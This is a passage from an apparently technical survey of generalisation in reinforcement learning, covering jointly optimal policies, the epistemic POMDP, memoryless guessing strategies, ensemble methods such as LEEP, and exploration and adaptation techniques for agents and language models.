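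The guarantee requires deterministic dynamics that are the same in every environment, so it does not cover a robot under varying gravity. Without such dynamics, replaying the same actions could lead to different states, and the averages would no longer describe a single decision. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the result is far from practice, and expect the exact boundary between tractable and intractable families to lie between their two conditions.

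### What a jointly optimal policy has to know

Irpan and Song construct two extreme examples in which an agent can memorise its training environments but can't generalise without mastering a function that is very hard to learn. In both examples, the states, actions and goals are strings of $m$ bits. The seed fixes the starting state and a goal $g$. The agent is given $g$ at the start of the episode and earns a reward of 1 for reaching it.

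The first is the earlier example with a hash function $w$, in which the agent sees the code $o = w(s)$ instead of the state $s$. An action flips chosen bits of the code, so the next observation is $o \oplus a$, where ⊕ flips each bit of $o$ for which $a$ has a 1. To reach the goal in one step, the agent has to choose

$$a = o \oplus w(g)$$

Suppose $m = 3$, the goal is 011, its code is 110 and the agent sees 101. The right action is 011, which flips the last two bits. The agent can learn from very little experience how its actions change what it sees. But it can't work out from this which code belongs to the goal, so even a model that predicts every future observation perfectly would not help it earn reward.

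An agent can still memorise the answer for each training seed by trial and error. With $m = 20$ there are about a million states, so finding one goal takes roughly half a million tries on average. If the codes follow no learnable pattern, learning 200 training goals takes about 100 million tries, and learning every possible goal takes hundreds of billions. For much larger $m$, even memorising a single goal becomes impractical. Irpan and Song don't mention this when they suppose that random search will find the goal.

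Their conclusion that a jointly optimal policy must be able to invert $w$ is not quite right, because the formula requires the code of a known goal, $w(g)$, and a hash function is easy to compute in that direction for anyone who knows it. A compact jointly optimal policy may therefore exist. The example is hard because the agent doesn't know $w$ and has to learn it from samples that reveal no pattern.

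In the second example, the agent sees the state, but the next state is $T(s,a)$, where $T$ is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone who hasn't made an enormous number of queries. An overfitted agent can begin every episode with the same action, recognise the training seed from the state that follows, and replay a memorised route, but it has no such route for a new seed. An optimal policy reaches the goal in one step where possible, so for every start and goal it has to choose an action with $T(s,a) = g$ if one exists. If $T$ behaves like a random function, no single action works for about 37% of these pairs, and the policy needs a longer route. Learning to generalise is therefore almost the same task as learning to predict the dynamics, unlike in the example with the scrambled codes.

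In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a related result for a much broader range of problems, though only for single decisions. In their setting, the process that generates the agent's situation can be changed, and the agent has a policy for each change. They describe this as the idealised case in which the agent knows which change has occurred, so together these policies correspond to a context-conditioned policy. They show that if the policies are optimal for a large enough set of changes, one can use them to reconstruct the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's reward.

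A small example shows how this is possible. An agent decides whether to take an umbrella without seeing the weather, and earns 1 if its choice suits the weather. It normally rains with probability $p$. Now suppose that someone makes it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of rain becomes $q + (1-q)p$, and an optimal agent switches to taking the umbrella when this reaches one half. If it switches at $q = 0.375$, then

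$$p = \frac{0.5 - q}{1 - q} = \frac{0.125}{0.625} = 0.2$$

An observer who sees only the agent's choices can therefore work out how often it rains. Richens and Everitt extend the idea to networks of many variables. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. They also prove a converse: an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for such changes.

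The theorem has exceptions for finely tuned problems, and it requires that some changes alter the best decision. That condition fails if a family varies only the wall textures in CoinRun, and a jointly optimal policy then doesn't need to encode anything about how the textures arise. The theorem also excludes decisions that affect the agent's reward by changing the state of the world, as actions in an MDP usually do. That restriction may not be essential. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title states that agents robust to such shifts learn causal world models "even under mediation", meaning even when decisions affect reward in this way.

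### The mix of training tasks

When the principle holds, a jointly optimal policy is best whatever the proportions of the training tasks, but those proportions can greatly affect what an agent learns.

In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents to learn about an environment over a series of tasks and to act on what they learn rather than on a fixed habit. To study when training encourages this, they analyse a problem with two actions and a context that the agent can see. The context is a pair of numbers, either (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6). The first action earns the first number and the second action earns the second, so the jointly optimal policy is to choose the action with the larger number.

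Their policy multiplies each number by a weight and adds a bias for each action, all adjustable. The weights let the policy respond to the context, while the biases favour an action regardless of context. Let ρ be the share of training tasks with the first context. In the idealised training process, if ρ is 0.5 and all parameters start at zero, the biases stay at zero, the weights grow, and the policy approaches the joint optimum.

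If the first context is more common, training initially builds up a preference for the first action in both contexts. From their equations one can calculate how the log-odds of the correct action in the second context change at the very start. The rate is proportional to

$$2.52 - 5\rho$$

This is negative when ρ is above 0.504, so training at first makes the agent worse in the rarer context even when the imbalance is slight. This happens because the two contexts' numbers differ by only 0.2, while a change in the biases affects both contexts at full strength. The policy therefore learns which action is usually right much faster than it learns to tell the contexts apart.

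In theory the setback is temporary, because the weights eventually grow large enough to overcome the biases, but it can last a long time. In a simulation with ρ = 0.8, the policy still preferred the first action in both contexts after 800,000 updates. With weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's parameters small, the preference could become permanent. At the weight-decay strength Chen, Shi and colleagues chose, policies trained with ρ at or below 0.3, or at or above 0.7, ended up strongly favouring one action in both contexts. Policies trained with ρ at 0.4 or 0.6 did almost as well as those trained on a balanced mix.

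This analysis concerns a policy with four parameters, and a language model may behave differently. But it shows that an agent can ignore a visible context even when the task has no conflict and there is enough data. One of the games Chen, Shi and colleagues use to train language models avoids this problem by design. The agent uses four buttons to move around a grid, and each new environment randomly reassigns the buttons to directions, so no button is best on average.

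### Looking for a predictor that works everywhere

Some methods aim directly for a policy that is optimal in each training environment. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, divide the policy into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the observation, and an action-predictor $q$, which chooses an action from those features. They look for a representation on which a single predictor is optimal in all training domains at once:

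$$q \in \arg\max_{q'} R_{c_i}(q' \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every training context } c_i$$

The idea is to discard features whose relation to the best action changes between domains. Suppose a blue background usually means the player should go left in one group of a game's levels, but right in another. A predictor that relies on the background can't be optimal in both groups, while one that relies on the position of the goal can. Sonar and colleagues hope to find the causes of successful actions this way. They report significantly better performance than standard methods in unseen domains, on a linear control problem, grid worlds and a robot that opens doors with varying physical properties.

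The method's benefit is less clear when the principle already holds. If some policy is optimal in every training environment, then any policy with the best training average must also be optimal in each of them, because a shortfall in one environment can't be made up in another. Ordinary training would therefore also find a policy in $\Pi^*_{\text{train}}$ if it reached the exact optimum. Conversely, every policy in that set satisfies the condition above if Φ passes on the whole observation and $q$ is the policy itself, so the condition doesn't narrow the set. Any advantage has to come from what happens before training reaches the optimum, or from limits on the representation and the predictor. These effects may well be important for real networks, but the condition alone doesn't guarantee them.

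If no policy is optimal in all the training domains, the condition may have no useful solution. Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors might reduce goal misgeneralisation if the training environments are diverse. That diversity is essential, because the condition can only rule out features that behave differently in different training domains. When every training level of CoinRun has its coin at the end, the end wall predicts the best action as well as the coin does, so a representation that records the wall but not the coin satisfies the condition.

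## With few training environments, is the jointly optimal policy the right target?

Imagine a robot that has to find the otters at a zoo. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. A robot that reads maps perfectly would do best to follow the map in every zoo, so a jointly optimal policy exists. But a robot trained in only a few zoos may recognise their maps without being able to read new ones. If following the map would lead it to the otters in fewer than 95% of new zoos, it would do better to peek.

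Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, use this example to argue that the best policy in training can be the wrong one to learn. The problem is more serious than in CoinRun, where several policies were optimal on the training levels and the agent could learn any of them. Peeking is not optimal in any of the training zoos, so a method that maximises training return will discard it.

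The robot can also mix the two strategies. Suppose it is confident about 70% of new maps and right about 99% of those, but right about only half of the others (the numbers are invented). It then succeeds 84% of the time if it always follows the map, and 98% of the time if it peeks whenever it isn't confident. Training gives the robot no reason to learn this mixture, because it can memorise all the training maps. With enough training zoos, it reads new maps correctly more than 95% of the time, and peeking everywhere no longer has an advantage.

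### The epistemic POMDP

The zoo is fully observed, since the map contains the answer. But the robot lacks the rule that connects maps to enclosures, and Ghosh and colleagues treat this rule as a hidden part of the environment.

Let $M$ be a set of rules that specifies the dynamics and rewards in every context in the family, including contexts the agent has never seen. In the example, $M$ describes every zoo. The agent starts with a prior belief $P(M)$ and receives evidence $D$ from the training environments. Bayes' rule combines these into a posterior belief $P(M \mid D)$. When the evidence is limited, this belief is spread over many sets of rules that agree about the training environments but disagree about others.

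A partially observed MDP is usually called a POMDP, and "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. In the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins with a random draw of $M$ from the posterior, and $M$ stays fixed until the episode ends. The full state is the pair $(M,s)$, as in state augmentation, but the agent observes only $s$.

Now let $J_M(\pi)$ be the average return of π over all contexts if the rules are $M$. Proposition 5.1 of the paper is that, if the true rules come from the prior, the return of π in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected test return given the evidence:

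$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\big[J_M(\pi) \mid D\big]$$

The proof takes one step, because both sides average the same returns over the same posterior. The result implies that the policy with the highest expected test return, which Ghosh and colleagues call Bayes-optimal, solves a partially observed problem even if every environment in the family is fully observed. This policy will often need memory, and if the agent has none, the best policy may have to be stochastic.

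The condition on the prior is hard to meet. The proposition guarantees nothing for an agent whose prior rules out the truth, and nobody can write down a realistic prior over all possible zoos. The proposition defines a target but gives no practical way to compute it.

### Guessing again after a mistake

Suppose an agent must name the garment in a picture. It loses one point for each wrong guess, and the episode ends when it guesses correctly. After training, the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the garment being a shirt, 0.3 to a coat and 0.1 to a dress.

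An agent with memory should work by elimination, starting with the most likely label. It then makes

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$$

wrong guesses on average. A memoryless agent can't tell which labels it has already tried. If it chooses label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and $y$ is correct, it needs $1/\pi(y)$ guesses on average. With beliefs $p(y)$, the expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

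$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

This is smallest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. Here that means guessing shirt 47% of the time, coat 33% and dress 19%, for an average of

$$\big(\sqrt{0.6}+\sqrt{0.3}+\sqrt{0.1}\big)^2 - 1 \approx 1.68$$

wrong guesses. Matching the beliefs exactly would give 2, which is no better than choosing uniformly at random. The square root gives unlikely labels extra weight because an agent that hardly ever tries them gets stuck for a long time when one of them is right.

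An agent that always guesses shirt is right on its first guess in 60% of cases, but in the other 40% the episode never ends. A jointly optimal policy also gives one fixed answer per picture, because it knows every label. Giving a fixed answer would also be best for an uncertain agent if the episode ended after one guess, as in ordinary image classification, but here the agent can guess again, which helps only if it changes its answer.

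Ghosh and colleagues ran this task on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in ten categories, with a limit of 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard method that learns Q-values with a neural network. To rule out poor exploration, they gave it the result of every possible guess for every training picture in advance. The agent learned to choose one label per picture and repeat it, so if its first guess on a test picture was wrong, it lost the full 20 points.

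The experiment compared the DQN agent with a version that guesses at random after its first mistake, and with an agent that works by elimination, using a separately trained classifier. All three did equally well in training, but the DQN agent did worst on test pictures. A jointly optimal policy exists and the pictures are fully visible, so a flaw in the benchmark doesn't explain this result.

This distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning less sharply than Ghosh and colleagues suggest. A classifier that can refer difficult pictures to a person also needs to account for its uncertainty, yet it never needs to refer any picture in a training set it has memorised. The need to account for uncertainty depends on whether the task offers a way to hedge, as tasks with many steps usually do.

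### Optimal in 99 cases out of 100

If one policy is optimal under every set of rules consistent with the evidence, the agent can follow it. But Ghosh and colleagues show in Proposition B.1 that a policy that is optimal under almost all of those sets can be worse than acting at random.

Suppose an agent can stay or switch at every step. Staying always earns 0. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, switching earns 1, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it loses $c$. Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 199$. Always switching is then optimal with 99% probability, but its expected reward per step is

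$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 199 = -1$$

An agent that picks actions by coin flip loses only 0.5 per step, and one that always stays loses nothing. The same reversal occurs for any $\varepsilon$ once $c$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon - 1$. In a variant with two ways to switch, the best memoryless policy, like action C in the earlier example, is not optimal under any of the possible rules.

Memory can help if the agent survives its first mistake. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that switches once, and continues only if switching earns 1, has an expected return of 7.9. But if the possible loss were 1,999, the expected loss from even one trial would exceed the expected gain, and the agent should always stay.

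The proposition holds only when the losses are large relative to the gains. If returns always lie between 0 and 1, a policy that is optimal with 99% probability can fall at most 0.01 short of the best expected return. The result is therefore more worrying for a robot that can break itself than for a video game with a limited score.

### Why added randomness is not enough

If the best memoryless policy has to randomise, making every policy more random is a simple but unreliable remedy. Many training methods already do this by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Ghosh and colleagues show that, in the guessing task with a single picture, this bonus gives exactly the right policy for one particular set of beliefs. In general, though, the bonus doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about, and their Proposition B.4 shows how badly the resulting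 policy can perform.

The example is a tree of left and right turns, with the goal at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row. Both are equally likely, and an agent that reaches the wrong end goes back to the top. The best memoryless policy picks the first turn at random and then keeps going the same way, which it can do because its position shows which side it is on. Half of its attempts succeed. A memoryless policy that never randomises would always go to the same place, so it would never reach the goal in one of the two cases.

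Now suppose the tree has ten levels of turns and the policy also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine later levels. Its success rate falls to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.19$$

per attempt. With 50 levels it would be about 0.3%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the tree gets deeper, any policy that is noticeably random everywhere loses almost all of the best policy's advantage over pure chance. The agent needs to be random where it is uncertain and decisive elsewhere.

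### Ensembles that disagree

To approximate this behaviour, Ghosh and colleagues developed LEEP, short for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP. It draws several overlapping samples from the training levels and trains a separate policy on each. Since each sample is a slightly different body of evidence, differences between the policies give a rough indication of what the evidence leaves open. LEEP combines the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ into

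$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

If every policy always goes left, the combined policy does too. If three always go left and one always goes right, the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas a plain average would go left 75% of the time. During training, each policy maximises its reward minus a penalty for differing from the combined policy. The penalty matters because the combined policy has a guaranteed return only if the separate policies are good and a single policy can easily imitate them.

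The experiments used 200 training levels in each of four Procgen games and an ensemble of four policies. LEEP clearly outscored PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test score fell below a random policy's during training, while LEEP's did not decline. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so using several policies explains only part of the gain. Ghosh and colleagues call their approximation crude because four policies can represent very little of what an agent might be uncertain about.

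Random actions are also an inefficient way to explore a maze. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, found that a policy can learn exploration behaviour that carries over to new levels. They rewarded agents for visiting as many different states as possible rather than for reaching the goal. With 200 training levels of Maze, the gap between training and test performance was 1.7% for these agents and 38.8% for agents trained on the normal reward. The researchers suggest that varied exploratory behaviour is harder to memorise than the route to a goal.

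The ExpGen method follows an ensemble of reward-seeking policies when they agree and switches to the exploring policy when they don't. It solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for the best earlier method.

They also made the walls and the goal invisible. An agent with memory can bump into walls until it recognises which training maze it is in, and theirs solved 85% of 128 training mazes this way. On new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. Inferring the context helps little when the agent has learned what to do only in contexts it has already seen.

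### Learning more from the same environments

Exploration can also help during training, by giving the agent better evidence from the environments it has. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) uses an ensemble to find states the agent is uncertain about and encourages it to visit them. This can help because states that are irrelevant to the best route in one level may be important in the next.

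Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the agent could have reached the test situations during training, a policy that is optimal from every state reachable in training is guaranteed to be optimal in the test too, but one that is optimal only in the states it visits is not. They trained agents on 40 starting situations in a grid of four rooms. More varied training data improved performance both from new starting points in familiar layouts and in layouts the agents could not have reached in training.

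Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, explain the benefit in new layouts with an example. In each of four training environments, an agent starts at a different end of a cross, with a different background colour, and has to reach the centre. Along the best routes, colour perfectly predicts the right direction, so the agent may learn to rely on colour instead of position. If it also visits the other ends of the cross in each environment, it sees every colour with every direction, and colour no longer predicts which way to go. An optimal policy never visits those states, so its actions there don't affect whether it is jointly optimal, but training on them can still determine which policy the agent learns.

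The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps and trains the agent only on the steps that follow. It improved results in unseen four-room layouts with both DQN and PPO. An alternative that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the environments but generalised less well, and its value estimates were less accurate. This suggests that the agent needs to learn the right action in the additional states, not just see them, although the experiments don't fully separate the two effects.

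More recent work shows that an agent can gain from an ensemble even after training. Policy distillation trains a new network to imitate a finished policy. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, distil one policy several times and average the copies. Under strong assumptions about symmetry and very wide networks, they prove that the average return in new environments falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

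$$\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, κ measures how far a test environment can be from the nearest training environment, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on details of the task and network. More copies reduce only the second term.

In one test, a robot arm had to reach a target with its shoulder placed somewhere on a circle around the target. With four training positions, copies of the agent scored about 1.17 in training. At new positions, a single copy scored 0.78, and 100 copies averaged together scored 0.98. A single copy trained on eight positions scored 1.11, so four more environments helped more than 99 more copies. In the harder four-room task, ten copies averaged together did significantly better in new layouts than the original agent, using about 12% more experience in the environments.

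This changes how to interpret LEEP's success. An ensemble may help because it hedges where evidence is lacking, or because averaging cancels the accidental errors of individual networks. In the second case, the jointly optimal policy is still the right target, and the ensemble comes closer to it.

### Training agents to adapt

Other recent methods train an agent to adapt during the test, so it doesn't have to fall back on random actions. One example comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Most offline methods deliberately avoid actions that the data don't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) instead builds on the epistemic POMDP. It fits several models of the environment to the data, treats them as samples from the posterior, and trains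 an agent with memory to do well on average across them.

In their simplest example, the agent has data on one slot machine, which pays out half the time, and none on a second. A sufficiently cautious agent always plays the first. The adaptive agent tries the second and then commits to whichever seems better. It loses slightly if the second machine is worse and gains much more if it is better. On 33 standard datasets, their method performed about as well overall as leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. In the more realistic tasks, it did best with data from poor behaviour and with medium-quality data that had moderate coverage. When the recorded behaviour is already good, an agent has less to gain from trying something else.

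Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also apply the idea to language models in *Beyond Markovian*. They note that ordinary reinforcement learning lets a model reach the best training score by memorising answers. In a small demonstration, a network had to output the token in its prompt three times in a row. The token was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. Repeating the prompt token is jointly optimal, but ordinary training taught the network to produce the training answers, which failed in the test. Their method, BARL, rewarded the network for abandoning sequences that had already failed. The network then found the new answer by elimination, so it earned the reward without necessarily having learned the general rule.

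On four sets of mathematics problems, BARL raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 60.3%, from 58.4% with GRPO, a standard method. The gains on two larger models were 1.6 and 0.4 percentage points. These gains are modest, and all three models are small. The comparison with FashionMNIST is also imperfect, because the language model receives no signal during the test that an attempt was wrong and has to assess this itself.

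Language agents that act in an environment do receive such feedback. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), training spans several episodes, so what an agent learns from a failure in one can help it in the next. This improved performance over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site. The agents also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

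An adaptive agent also benefits from knowing when it is uncertain. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) measures this by running a policy network $N$ times with random parts switched off. The uncertainty about an observation is the entropy of the average policy minus the average entropy of the separate runs. If $p_i$ gives the action probabilities on run $i$, $\bar p$ is their average and $\mathcal{H}$ stands for entropy, this is

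$$U = \mathcal{H}(\bar p) - \frac{\mathcal{H}(p_1) + \dots + \mathcal{H}(p_N)}{N}$$

If half the runs give left a probability of one and the other half give right a probability of one, $U$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If every run gives each direction a probability of one half, $U$ is zero, although the average policy is equally random in both cases. The agent in the tree needs to distinguish these cases, and an entropy bonus cannot do that.

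### Two families of environments

Irpan and Song ask whether a benchmark permits one policy that is optimal in all its environments. Ghosh and colleagues ask what a learner should do when it has seen only some of them. The two arguments are compatible because Irpan and Song's principle is about the actual training and test environments, while Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic argument covers every set of rules that could be true given the evidence.

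If a policy π is optimal under every set of rules consistent with the evidence, it is also Bayes-optimal, because a joint optimum is best under any weighting of those rules, including the agent's beliefs. In this case the agent's beliefs don't need to be accurate, as long as they don't rule out the truth. If the benchmark also satisfies the principle, π is jointly optimal there too, apart from contexts of probability zero, and the two arguments support the same policy.

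In the FashionMNIST task, a jointly optimal policy exists under the true labels, but the training pictures are not enough to identify it, because other labellings that fit them require different guesses on new pictures. Conversely, the principle can fail even when the evidence leaves only one possible set of rules. For example, an agent that chooses among A, B and C may know exactly how rewards work and how common each context is, but not see which context it is in. It should then choose the option with the highest average reward under those rules.

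Missing evidence therefore adds another unavoidable loss to the losses from a hidden context. This added loss is the irreducible regret of the epistemic POMDP, where the possible sets of rules take the place of contexts. It is 0.5 in the guessing example with memory, because someone who knew the label would make no mistakes. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a related theoretical result that, for some families of environments, no learner can find the optimal policy for each new environment without a chance to adapt. The paper therefore aims for good performance across environments instead of optimality in each.

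Unlike the loss from a hidden context, this one shrinks as the agent trains in more environments. Prior knowledge can also reduce it. If a designer knows that rotating a robot arm and its target together doesn't change the task, a few training positions can be enough to determine what to do at every angle. The physical equations that Chapman and colleagues use to predict nearby contexts serve a similar purpose. Without such knowledge, an agent trained on 200 levels may fall short on a benchmark that fully satisfies the principle, even if it has learned all that can be learned from those levels.
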